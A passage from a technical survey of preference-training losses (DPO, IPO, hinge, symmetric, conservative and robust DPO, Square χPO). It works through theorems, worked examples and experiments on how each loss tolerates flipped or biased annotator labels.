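The first term is the clean loss, scaled down. The bracket has the same value at z and −z, so it carries no information about which response is better. In all three losses, it penalises large margins in either direction.

| Loss | f(z) + f(−z) at z = 0 | At z = 1 | At z = 3 |
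|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.63 | 3.10 |
| Hinge | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(z)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A loss is symmetric if the sum in the bracket is constant, as it is for the sigmoid loss. Uniform flips then rescale the average loss and add a constant, so a policy with a lower loss than another on clean labels also has a lower loss on noisy ones. This holds for any model and any flip rate below 1/2, even if the rate is unknown. The hinge loss is symmetric only between −1 and 1, where it is a straight line. The Savage loss is non-convex and resistant to outliers, but it isn't symmetric, since its sum rises from 0.50 at z = 0 to 0.91 at z = 3.

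*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that a symmetric loss tolerates uniform label flips. It extends the result to flip rates that vary between examples, provided some classifier has zero loss on the clean data. Varying rates weight each example's loss by 1 − 2ε, where ε is that example's flip rate. A classifier with zero loss on every example minimises any such weighted sum, but if none exists, the weights can change which classifier minimises the sum.

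van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, show that symmetry is also necessary if flips must preserve the ranking of all classifiers, including randomised ones. They show as well that the only convex symmetric losses are straight lines. If f is convex and f(z) = K − f(−z), then −f is convex too, and only a straight line can be both. They call the simplest useful case, 1 − z, the unhinged loss, because it is the hinge without the clamp at zero.

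SymPO, from *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applies symmetric losses to the margin in preference training. It uses the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which resembles the hinge loss but is flat on both sides. The sigmoid loss has a slope of only 0.045 at z = −3, so a label that the model strongly contradicts has almost no influence. The same paper describes the loss in ROPO (Liang and colleagues) as a weighted mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses.

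A drawback of symmetric losses is that disagreement among annotators no longer limits the margin. If 51% of annotators prefer a response, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as z grows, just as it would if all of them did. The average ramp loss is lowest at any margin of at least 1, and the unhinged loss has no minimum unless something else bounds the scores. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the order of rewards but not their size. Size matters for a policy because the gap between rewards determines how far training moves the policy from the reference. Like DPO on unanimous labels, the sigmoid loss has no finite target margin even on near-ties, although its slope shrinks quickly at large margins.

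Nishimori and colleagues also claim that asymmetric noise reduces to uniform noise. In their noise model, labels flip at one rate when the first response is truly better and at another when the second is. Swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the margin, so they argue that only the average rate matters. The argument holds if the order of presentation is random, but it fails for their own motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality.

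Suppose the first response in each pair comes from GPT-4 and the second from an older model, and GPT-4's response is better in 40% of pairs. Annotators label those pairs correctly but mislabel 40% of the rest. The average flip rate is 24%, yet 64% of the labels favour GPT-4. A reward model whose only input is which model wrote each response will learn to prefer GPT-4, whereas clean labels, or uniform flips at 24%, would have taught it to prefer the older model. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, keeps the general claim. A symmetric loss does not remove this kind of content-dependent bias.

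### Why convex losses can fail

The best margins for a single pair all have the right sign, so uniform flips don't reverse what a sufficiently flexible model learns from enough data. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that any calibrated loss then leads to the same decisions with and without flips. A restricted model, however, can't give every pair its best margin, and flips can change the trade-off between pairs.

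Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that uniform label flips can reduce a trained linear classifier to the accuracy of random guessing, even on data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. As van Rooyen and colleagues restate the theorem, such data exist for every convex potential, which is a differentiable convex loss that never increases, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large margins. The logistic and exponential losses are both convex potentials. The construction needs a classifier with no constant term. Preference margins never have one, because swapping the two responses must reverse the margin's sign.

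A version with preference pairs shows the mechanism. Let the margin be a weighted sum of two feature differences between the better and the worse response, accuracy and length:

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The more accurate response is always better, so a policy that rewards only accuracy gets all four comparisons right. Minimising the average loss gives these margins:

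| Loss | Clean labels: comparisons 1, 2, and 3–4 | With 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | All grow without limit | 1.64, 0.73, −0.05 |
| Hinge | All at least 1 | 1, 1, −0.14 |
| Squared | 1.13, 0.58, −0.05 | 0.68, 0.35, −0.03 |

With clean labels, the logistic loss can raise the weight on accuracy until every margin is large. When some labels are flipped, a very large margin on comparison 1 adds too much loss, so the weight on accuracy stays modest and contributes only 0.08 to the other margins. A positive weight on length then improves comparison 2 with the least added loss, since it raises the loss on comparisons 3 and 4 by relatively little each. The model therefore prefers longer answers and gets half the comparisons wrong.

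The squared loss is not a convex potential because it rises again beyond z = 1. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, prove that uniform flips multiply its best linear solution by 1 − 2ε, which leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged. This result is the classical form of IPO's equivalence between flips and regularisation, and it applies directly to policies whose log-ratio gaps are linear in their weights. Manwani and Sastry suggest that it should hold for any family of classifiers. It does hold for any family that contains every positive multiple of each of its members, because shrinking all the targets by the same factor shrinks the best fit by that factor. They also show that the squared loss does not tolerate flip rates that vary between examples.

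In the last row of the table, the squared loss gets comparisons 3 and 4 wrong with or without flips. It is tolerant in the sense that flips don't lower its accuracy, but its accuracy on clean data is already as low as the logistic loss's becomes with flips. A theorem about noise tolerance compares training on noisy labels with training on clean labels under the same loss, so it can't show that IPO gives a better policy than DPO.

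The unhinged loss with a penalty on large weights ranks all four comparisons correctly at any flip rate below 1/2, because flips only rescale its solution. Van Rooyen and colleagues ran a simulation on Long and Servedio's type of data, with 800 training examples and 40% of the labels flipped. The average error was 42% for the hinge loss and zero for the unhinged loss.

They also prove that strong regularisation of the weights makes ordinary losses tolerant of flipped labels. It keeps all scores near zero, where any smooth loss is nearly linear and so close to the unhinged loss. With a large enough penalty, the hinge loss gives exactly the unhinged solution. Preference training starts in a similar state, with every margin at zero, so flips multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2ε and leave its direction unchanged. As margins grow, the logistic loss gradually loses this property because of its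 curvature, while the hinge loss keeps it until a margin reaches 1 or −1. Stopping early can therefore protect against the failure in the example as well as against memorised labels. Im and Li base their error bounds, which the next section covers, on this early phase of training.

### Conservative DPO

A developer who has an estimate of ε can build it into the loss. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in *A note on DPO with noisy preferences & relationship to IPO*. As Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, present it, the loss for each recorded label is

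(1 − ε) · f(z) + ε · f(−z), with f the logistic loss.

This is label smoothing, an older technique that replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε. Since log(1 + exp(z)) = z + log(1 + exp(−z)), the formula simplifies to f(z) + εz. The added term penalises large margins, so even a pair labelled only once has a finite target, z = log((1 − ε)/ε). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the target gap is 22.

Conservative DPO, like IPO, has a finite target. With the same β, the two targets are equal when log((1 − ε)/ε) = 1, which means ε ≈ 0.27. With this ε, conservative DPO has a slope of 0.68 for a label at z = −3, and its slope never exceeds 1 − ε = 0.73. IPO's slope at z = −3 is 8, and it has no upper bound.

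The method is easy to use because PyTorch's implementation of the DPO loss has a setting for ε, called "label_smoothing". Hugging Face's TRL, a popular library for preference training, has the same setting. The *TRL documentation* lists a range of 0 to 0.5 and a default of 0, which gives ordinary DPO.

Conservative DPO does not undo the flips, however. With many labels per pair, flips have already moved the recorded share towards one half, and smoothing moves it further. If 80% of careful annotators prefer a response and the flip rate is 20%, the ideal margin is 1.39. The flips lower the recorded share to 68% and DPO's margin to 0.75. Smoothing then lowers the share to 60.8% and the margin to 0.44. The method protects against single labels that look certain, but it weakens preferences that repeated labels have already measured.

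Chowdhury and colleagues derive conservative DPO as an upper bound on a different loss, the exact negative log-likelihood of a flipped label:

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(z) + ε · σ(−z)].

They reject both losses because their averages over the flips differ from the DPO loss on clean labels. For the exact likelihood, this objection is weaker than it looks. With many labels and the right ε, the average loss is smallest at σ(z) = p, the true preference, because the predicted probability after flips then matches the recorded share. In the example, the exact likelihood recovers the ideal margin of 1.39. It also gives little weight to labels that contradict the model's prediction, with a slope of 0.12 at z = −3 for ε = 0.2. But it is not convex and, like DPO, has no minimum for a pair with one label.

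### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues instead look for a loss that equals the clean DPO loss on average over the flips. Call it g. If the true label gives a margin of z, the recorded label gives z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε, so g must satisfy

(1 − ε) · g(z) + ε · g(−z) = f(z)

for every z. Writing the same equation for −z and solving the pair gives

g(z) = [(1 − ε) · f(z) − ε · f(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

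This correction comes from Natarajan and colleagues' 2013 work on classification with noisy labels. With the logistic loss, it gives robust DPO (rDPO), which simplifies to

g(z) = f(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

Conservative DPO therefore adds a multiple of z to the DPO loss, which restrains the margin, while robust DPO subtracts one, which increases it faster. Chowdhury and colleagues give the slopes as σ(−z) − ε for conservative DPO, σ(−z) for DPO, and σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for robust DPO. Robust DPO applies its larger slope to correct and flipped labels alike, so it moves faster in the wrong direction on a flipped label. Because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, it still moves faster in the right direction on average.

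Some of that speed comes only from a larger gradient, which acts like a higher learning rate. At the start of training with ε = 0.4, the average slope towards the better response is 0.02 for conservative DPO, 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for robust DPO. A comparison after a fixed number of steps at one learning rate can therefore favour robust DPO even before its correction for bias matters. Optimisers such as Adam remove much of this advantage because they rescale the gradient.

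Robust DPO also has more random variation. Label flips alone give its loss on a pair a variance of ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)². At z = 3, the standard deviation is 2.0 for ε = 0.2 and 7.3 for ε = 0.4, compared with a clean loss of 0.05. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance is bounded if the division by 1 − 2ε is dropped and the model's scores are bounded. Dropping the division doesn't change the minimiser, but it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio does not improve.

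In Section 5 of their paper, Chowdhury and colleagues say that the same formula gives robust versions of IPO and of the normalised hinge loss, and that these remain unbiased. They do not write the losses out. For the squared loss, expanding the formula gives

g(z) = (z − 1/(1 − 2ε))² + a constant.

Robust IPO is thus ordinary IPO with a larger target for the gap, 1/(2τ(1 − 2ε)), which is equivalent to replacing τ with τ(1 − 2ε). (Chowdhury and colleagues write IPO with a target of 1/2, which becomes 1/(2(1 − 2ε)).) Applying conservative DPO's label smoothing to the squared loss also gives IPO, but with the original target multiplied by 1 − 2ε. A developer could get the same result as either correction by tuning τ.

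For the normalised hinge, the formula gives three straight lines:

- Below z = −1, the slope is −(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).
- Between −1 and 1, it is −1/(1 − 2ε).
- Above z = 1, it is −ε/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, the slopes are −1.33, −1.67 and −0.33. The slope becomes steeper at z = −1, so the loss is no longer convex. The loss also keeps falling beyond z = 1, where the ordinary hinge is flat, so the correction removes the stopping point that distinguishes the hinge from the logistic loss.

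The next table gives the best margin for a pair with one label, in general and, in brackets, for ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Uncorrected | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Infinite | log((1 − ε)/ε) (1.39) | Infinite, loss unbounded below |
| Squared | 1 | 1 − 2ε (0.6) | 1/(1 − 2ε) (1.67) |
| Hinge | Any z ≥ 1 | 1 | Infinite, loss unbounded below |

On a single label, the ordinary logistic loss levels off near zero, but robust DPO's loss has no lower limit. Its slope never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε) in size, or 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%, so it drives the responses in a memorised pair apart faster than DPO does. The correction is unbiased when averaged over many flips, but a network that memorises pairs is trained on only one label for each. Robust DPO therefore needs either repeated labels or a model that generalises across similar pairs, in addition to early stopping, which DPO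 already needs. Robust IPO has a finite target even on one label, though at the same flip rate it moves a flipped pair to −1.67 instead of −1.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows ε, and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. Errors in the two directions have unequal costs. Take again a true preference of 80% and a true flip rate of 20%, so that the recorded share is 68% and the ideal margin is 1.39:

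| Flip rate assumed by robust DPO | Best margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 2.94 |
| 0.32 or more | No finite minimum |

Robust DPO generally has a finite best margin for a pair only if the recorded share of dissenting labels is larger than the assumed flip rate ε′. Overestimating the rate therefore leaves the pairs on which annotators agree most without a finite best margin. For IPO, a wrong rate multiplies every pair's average target by the same factor, (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′), where ε is the true rate. Assuming 30% when the true rate is 20% makes the average targets 1.5 times as large.

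The agreement rates in the first section make overestimates of ε likely. A developer who attributes a 27.4% disagreement rate between annotators to random flips would set ε to about 16%, or to 27.4% if they mistook the disagreement rate for the flip rate. If all of that disagreement comes from near-ties, the correct setting is zero, and robust DPO with either value would turn differences of opinion into strong preferences.

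## What has been proved about training on noisy preferences

The calculations so far concerned single pairs, small examples or unlimited data. Several theorems bound the error of a policy trained on a finite number of noisy pairs. They use different losses, noise models and measures of error, so together they don't provide a ranking of the squared, hinge and logistic losses.

### The first steps of training

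Only Im and Li cover the whole GPO family. Their theorem handles both of their noise models, random flips at rate ε and near-tie errors with temperature ω. To make the problem tractable, they reduce preference learning to a choice between the same two one-token responses for every prompt, such as "yes" and "no", with each correct for half of the prompts. The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector x of d numbers, and they analyze only the last layer of weights.

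The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. Each half of the prompts follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian, with density proportional to exp(κ m·x). Here m is the class's mean direction, and κ measures how tightly prompts cluster around it. The theorem uses the normalised concentration γ = 2κ/d and the angle 2φ between the two mean directions. The true log-odds of "yes" are κ(m_yes − m_no)·x, so under near-tie noise annotators err most on prompts midway between the classes.

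At the start of training every margin is zero, so every label has the same slope, f′(0). Gradient descent therefore first moves the weights in the direction

−f′(0) · (1/N) · Σ sᵢxᵢ,

where N is the number of pairs and sᵢ is +1 for a recorded "yes" and −1 for a recorded "no". Up to scale, this is the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled classes. The choice of loss affects only its length. Random flips shrink the systematic part of the average by 1 − 2ε, while more data shrinks the random part.

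With γ = 1, for example, an embedding's average component along its own class direction is at least 0.41. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels reduces this bound to 0.41(1 − 2ε). With N pairs, the proof allows for a sampling error of √(4 log N/N) in the average. The reduced bound exceeds this error up to a flip rate of 30% with 1,000 pairs, 43% with 10,000 and 47% with 100,000.

The theorem turns this into a bound on the test error, the share of new prompts on which the margin has the wrong sign. Suppose that the classes are concentrated and well separated, that training is short, and that N ≥ 25 and d ≥ 64. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the test error is at most

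c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))) whenever ε ≤ 1/2 − A · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N).

Here c is a constant, and A grows as the classes get closer. With d = 512, the exponential is 0.47 for γ = 1/8, 0.06 for γ = 1/4 and 0.00004 for γ = 1/2. For concentrated data, the error therefore stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. The bound for near-tie noise is the same, except that the permitted noise differs by a term of order 1/d.

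A second result requires neither separation nor short training. Reversing every label in the dataset reverses the sign of the learned weights and so of every prediction. The expected errors at flip rates ε and 1 − ε therefore add up to 1. At ε = 1/2, the expected error is 1/2 and its curve has no curvature, so the error is roughly linear in ε near that point. The argument works for any f, but it requires margins that are linear in the model's weights.

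These results don't rank the losses, because smooth losses differ near z = 0 only in slope and curvature, and the theorem covers only a phase of training in which curvature hardly matters. In the theorem, f appears only in the limit on training time, which is inversely proportional to the largest value of |f″| for z ≥ 0. That value is 1/4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss. For the hinge, the direction of the weights doesn't change until some margin reaches 1, although Im and Li don't use this to extend their time limit.

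The permitted phase is extremely short. The formal conditions include

γ/(5(γ + 2)) − cos φ − 2√δ > 0,

where δ limits how far the classifier may turn from its initial direction. The first term is always below 1/5, so δ must be below 0.01. For the logistic loss, no margin can then exceed about 0.01, which means that every predicted probability is still between 49.7% and 50.3%. With β = 0.1, training has changed the odds between the two responses by at most about 10%.

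The same inequality requires cos φ < 1/5, so the two mean directions must be at least 157° apart. Another condition is tan φ ≤ √(log N), and the two conditions together require more than 26 billion training pairs. This upper limit on φ comes from one step of the proof, and a sharper argument might remove it, since classes that are further apart should be easier to learn. A different step needs correcting because it bounds the average of N/2 independent sideways deviations by 4/N, when such an average typically has a length of order 1/√N. The corrected term is still smaller than the sampling error of order √(log N/N), so correcting the step probably doesn't change the order of the threshold.

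Im and Li checked the spherical model on Llama-3.1-8B embeddings of statements from Anthropic's persona datasets. The standard deviation of the embeddings' lengths was below 1% of the average length, and their average cosine similarity with the class mean was 0.96. These results support the assumption that the clusters are tight, but not that they are far apart. If the paper's separate measurements of the distance between class means are on the same scale, the means were only about 8° apart for one behaviour and 2° for another. The averaging argument explains well why large datasets tolerate many random label flips, but the numerical guarantee doesn't apply to these data.

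### Robust DPO with a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues study the policy reached at the end of training, when the robust DPO loss is minimised. They assume that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the learner knows ε. Their clearest results are for log-linear policies, in which log π(y|x) is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response, minus a normalising term. These results also assume that the weights θ have bounded length and that the reference policy's responses vary in every feature direction.

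With high probability, the distance between the learned weights and the weights θ* of the optimal policy is of order

1/(mβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/N).

The constant m is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over all permitted margins. The distance includes only feature directions in which the two responses of a pair differ. A second theorem bounds how much reward the learned policy loses relative to the optimal one. This bound is of the same order, multiplied by the maximum reward and by a factor for how well the reference policy covers the features. If the observed pairs leave some feature direction uncovered, the bound has an additional term of order N^(−1/4).

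To keep the bound constant at a flip rate of ε, the number of pairs must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. The permitted margins can matter more than the flips, because the bound on N also contains 1/m², which is about 91 if margins may reach 2 and about 22,600 if they may reach 5.

Two of the assumptions remove the problem robust DPO has with memorised labels. Bounded weights guarantee that the loss has a minimum even on a single label. A small √(d/N) requires many more pairs than parameters, so the policy can't memorise each pair separately. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a bound for neural networks, but it contains a term that doesn't shrink as N grows.

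The theorem gives no bound for ordinary or conservative DPO on noisy labels, so it can't show that robust DPO is better than either. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for DPO on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues extend the unbiased correction to the squared and hinge losses but state no error rate for them.

For the squared loss with a log-linear policy, the margin is linear in θ, so IPO is ordinary least squares and its solution is proportional to the targets. Robust IPO multiplies every target by 1/(1 − 2ε), so if nothing else limits the weights, it moves them in the same direction as IPO but further, on every dataset. Standard regression theory gives an error of order √(d/N)/(β(1 − 2ε)), which is better than the bound for the logistic loss because it lacks the factor 1/m. But the least-squares solution approaches the best linear fit to 2p − 1, which generally differs from the Bradley-Terry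 policy. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, that policy is the right target, and it is the one the logistic loss has.

### A squared loss on probabilities

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that does shrink with N for general policy classes, including neural networks. It builds on χPO (Huang and colleagues, 2024), a variant of DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence is ½(E_{y∼π}[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1), so it rises steeply when the policy makes a response much more likely than it was under the reference policy.

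Solving the objective with both penalties gives an implicit reward of β(u + log u), up to a constant, where u = π(y)/π_ref(y). DPO's implicit reward is β log u. The extra u term limits how far the same margin moves the policy. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2, and a rejected response that keeps its reference probability, the preferred response becomes 485 million times as likely as under the reference policy with DPO's formula, but 18 times as likely with the extra term.

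Zhou and colleagues then replace the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. For a recorded preference this is (1 − σ(z))², with z computed from the new implicit reward. This function is the Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues had already listed in the GPO family, though Zhou and colleagues present their work as the first use of the Brier score as an alignment loss. Its combination with the chi-squared penalty is new, as is the proof.

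Their theorem covers deliberate label flips and corrupted labels at once. The deliberate flips come from randomised response, a standard way of protecting annotators' privacy, which flips each label at a known rate ε before the developer sees it. A privacy parameter of 1 corresponds to a flip rate of 27%. Their method corrects for these flips by writing labels as ±1 and multiplying them by 1/(1 − 2ε), as robust IPO does with its targets. Corruption means that, with probability α, a label comes from an arbitrary distribution that can differ from pair to pair. The developer doesn't need to know α or which labels are corrupted.

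Suppose corruption happens before the privacy step. For a suitable β, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the learned policy loses at most the following amount of reward relative to any chosen policy π*, up to a constant factor:

K · [ (1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(log(|Π|/ζ)/N) + √α ].

|Π| is the number of candidate policies; for a linear model, log|Π| is roughly the number of parameters. The factor K contains exp(2R), where R is the maximum reward, and the square root of the average of π*/π_ref over responses from π*. The result requires the Bradley-Terry model, a bounded implicit reward, and a set of candidates that contains the optimum of the regularised objective. If corruption comes after the privacy step, √α becomes √(α/(1 − 2ε)), because the correction enlarges the corrupted labels too.

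More data shrinks the first term but not √α, and some remaining error is unavoidable. If 52% of annotators prefer a response and 5% of labels are corrupted against it, the recorded share is 49.4%, and no loss can recover the true majority from that pair alone. The bound is also large. Ignoring the hidden constant, even with a maximum reward of 1 and K at its smallest possible value, exp(2) ≈ 7.4, the corruption term exceeds the maximum reward once α passes 2%. Zhou and colleagues believe a sharper proof could replace √α with α.

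Random flips at an unknown rate are a special case of this corruption, with α equal to the flip rate. The theorem therefore applies even when the flip rate is unknown, but the policy then has the error that more data can't remove. If ε is known and α is zero, the error falls as 1/√N. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy in the set, although the loss isn't convex.

The method shares little with IPO beyond a square.

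| | IPO | Square χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity squared | Margin minus a target | Predicted probability minus the label |
| Penalty on leaving the reference | KL | KL and chi-squared |
| Loss for a label at z = −3 | 16 | 0.91 |
| Best margin for a single label | 1 | Any z at or above a preset cap |

The bounded loss limits the effect of any corrupted label, whereas IPO's loss on a strongly contradicted label has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues use that bound to motivate the method, so their theorem doesn't support a claim that IPO is robust. They also use repeated self-play to extend the method to preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, and they separately extend it to privacy for prompts and responses. The algorithm for private prompts and responses isn't computationally efficient, and they treat it as a theoretical benchmark.

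### When the right order is enough

The symmetric losses of SymPO recover the order of rewards but not their size. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the order is enough for the modest goal of a higher average true reward than the reference policy's. Suppose the learned reward r satisfies r(a) > r(b) whenever response a has a higher true reward than response b. If the reference policy π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, and at least two responses differ in true reward, then the policy π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) has a higher average true reward than π_ref for every β > 0.

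The change in average true reward equals the covariance, under π_ref, between the true reward and exp(r/β), divided by the average of exp(r/β). If r preserves the true reward's ranking, exp(r/β) rises with the true reward, so the covariance is positive and the average true reward increases. The theorem gives no size for the improvement, which can be arbitrarily small.

Nishimori and colleagues connect this to noisy labels in two further steps. Uniform flips don't change which reward minimises a symmetric loss, and they argue that minimising any calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward. The logistic, squared and hinge losses are calibrated as well. For scores, however, calibration alone isn't enough. In the earlier example, 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, but with equally frequent pairs the losses order the responses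 differently:

| Loss | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| Squared, logistic | B, A, C |
| Unhinged, with a penalty on large scores | B, A, C |
| Hinge | A and B tied, then C |
| Sigmoid, ramp | A, B, C |

The sigmoid and ramp losses get the order right because they are bounded. Once a margin is large, widening it barely lowers the loss, so the strong preference for B over C can't outweigh A's two narrow wins. The unhinged loss is symmetric but unbounded, and it gets the order wrong. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and each response has its own score, the squared and logistic losses also preserve the ranking under uniform flips. The improvement theorem then covers DPO and IPO too, so it gives no reason to replace them.

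The earlier GPT-4 example is an exception to the reduction of asymmetric noise to uniform noise that Nishimori and colleagues claim in the 2026 version. The average loss shows where the reduction fails. Let ε₁ be the flip rate when the first response is truly better and ε₂ the rate when the second is. Let R₁ and R₂ be the parts of the clean average loss that come from these two kinds of pair. For a symmetric loss, the average noisy loss is

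(1 − 2ε₁)R₁ + (1 − 2ε₂)R₂ + a constant.

If the order of presentation is random, R₁ = R₂ for every reward, and the noise only rescales the loss. Otherwise the noise gives more weight to one kind of pair, which can change the best reward. The published lemma relies on swapping the responses at random before training. Swapping leaves the average loss unchanged and makes the flip rates of the two labels equal, but whether a label flips can still depend on what the pair contains. The tolerance theorem for symmetric losses requires flips to be independent of the pair's contents.

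ROPO's loss lies between the logistic and symmetric losses. Liang and colleagues designed it to lower the gradient of pairs whose labels look doubtful to the model. As a weighted mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses, it has the form

a · log(1 + exp(−z)) + b/(1 + exp(z)),

and its slope has size σ(−z) · (a + bσ(z)). As z falls, the slope tends to a, compared with a/2 + b/4 at the start of training. Strongly contradicted labels therefore lose influence during training only if b is more than twice a. With b = 4a, a label at z = −3 has 0.76 times its initial slope, against 1.9 times under the logistic loss alone.

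The mixture limits the margin on disputed pairs, though less tightly than the logistic loss does. With many labels per pair and 20% flips, its best margin for b = 4a is 2.7, compared with 1.39 for the logistic loss and no finite value for the sigmoid loss. The mixture is symmetric only when a = 0, so the exact tolerance result doesn't apply to it otherwise. Nishimori and colleagues note that ROPO also filters out suspect pairs, uses rejection sampling, assumes uniform flips, and adds settings to tune.

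### Ordinary DPO on flipped labels

Wills and colleagues prove no theorem about flipped labels, but their bounds hold for any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, including those that flips produce. If flips are uniform, contextual preference accuracy (how often the policy moves towards the chosen response) on noisy judgements equals (1 − 2ε) times the accuracy on clean ones, plus ε. A policy's shortfall from the best possible clean accuracy is therefore at most

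√2 · √(excess logistic loss on noisy labels)/(1 − 2ε).

An excess loss of 0.01 guarantees a clean accuracy within 14 percentage points of the best when no labels are flipped, within 24 points when 20% are flipped, and only within 71 points when 40% are. The guarantee applies to ordinary DPO, which can be trained without knowing the flip rate.

Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss of a network that has bounded scores and minimises the average loss on N pairs. The bound is a sum of four terms, which account for the network's limited capacity, its freedom to fit noise, a sampling error of order 1/√N, and the failure of the Bradley-Terry model. Uniform label flips generally increase the last term, but the increase can be small. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, flipping 20% of the labels adds at most 0.0002 to the excess loss if the three responses are equally common.

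Flips also let the theory cover deterministic preferences, which it otherwise excludes. If a always beats both b and c, and b always beats c, flipping labels at a rate of 20% makes all three log-odds 1.39. These don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, but the resulting excess loss is at most 0.018. The analysis covers only the logistic loss, so it doesn't show how IPO or the hinge loss would compare.

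### What the assumptions leave out

| Result | Loss | Must the flip rate be known? | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li | Smooth GPO losses and the hinge | No | Margins still close to zero |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Robust DPO | Yes | Exact minimum, bounded weights |
| Zhou and colleagues | Squared error of a probability | Only for privacy flips | Exact minimum |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Symmetric losses | No | Exact minimum, unlimited data |
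| Wills and colleagues | Logistic | No | Exact minimum, bounded scores |

Only Zhou and colleagues' corruption model allows arbitrary errors that depend on content. Im and Li suggest that their theorem would also apply when each label has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. That is reasonable if the rates are unrelated to the embeddings, but if they are related, the flips can push the first training step in the wrong direction, and more data won't correct it.

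Suppose the better response always scores 0.5 higher on accuracy. It is also longer by 1 in half the pairs and shorter by 1 in the other half. Annotators label the first half correctly but choose the longer, worse response in 40% of the second half. The average flip rate is 20%, and the correct label is still the more likely one for every pair. The first gradient step gives accuracy a weight proportional to 0.3 and length a weight proportional to 0.4. When the better response is shorter, its margin is proportional to 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.25, so the policy ranks half of all pairs incorrectly. If the 20% of flips were random across all pairs, the weight on length would be zero and the policy would rank every pair correctly.

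All three losses share this first step. In this example, longer training corrects the error under each loss, because two weights are enough to give both kinds of pair a positive margin. Stopping early therefore protects against random flips but can preserve a bias towards length.

The results relevant to long training, which concern the exact minimum of the loss, all assume either some limit on the policies or unlimited data. None gives a useful bound for a large network that has memorised one label per pair, the case where IPO and DPO differ most in how they treat flipped labels.

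## Comparisons on preference data as collected

In experiments without added noise, the squared, hinge and logistic losses have produced models of similar quality whenever researchers tuned β for each loss. Larger differences appear mainly where every loss used the same β, or where the hinge loss left out the reference policy. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and use models that are now old and small, so their scores are out of date, but they still directly test the theory in the earlier sections.

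### Six losses on one curve

Tang and colleagues compared all six losses in the GPO family on the Reddit summarisation data. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels and treated its judgements as the truth, using it both to relabel the training pairs and to evaluate the trained policies. The policies were much smaller T5 models (the paper gives 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another). They were compared with a fixed "golden" policy, which had been trained with online IPO against the same preference model.

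For each loss they swept β, tried two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. With a batch size of 32 and about 93,000 pairs in the dataset, each run goes through the data roughly seven times. That should be enough repetition for any harm from memorised labels to appear.

As training moved the policies away from their starting point, their win rate against the golden policy rose and then fell. Plotted against KL divergence, the win-rate curves of the six losses nearly coincide and peak at similar heights and divergences. DPO's loss has no minimum on unanimous labels, but this did not visibly lower its curve. The test was fairly coarse, since each win rate comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the prompts came from the training set.

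The losses differed in which β worked best. Tang and colleagues took the 90th percentile of the win rates at each β as an estimate of the best achievable result. By this measure, the squared loss and the truncated quadratic peaked at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. For the logistic loss, Tang and colleagues also report a β of about 1 as the best overall across training, so the optimum for that loss isn't sharply defined.

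The Taylor expansion predicts that DPO needs twice the β of IPO, not ten times. The values of β that the paper mentions are all powers of ten, which are too far apart to distinguish a factor of two from a larger one.

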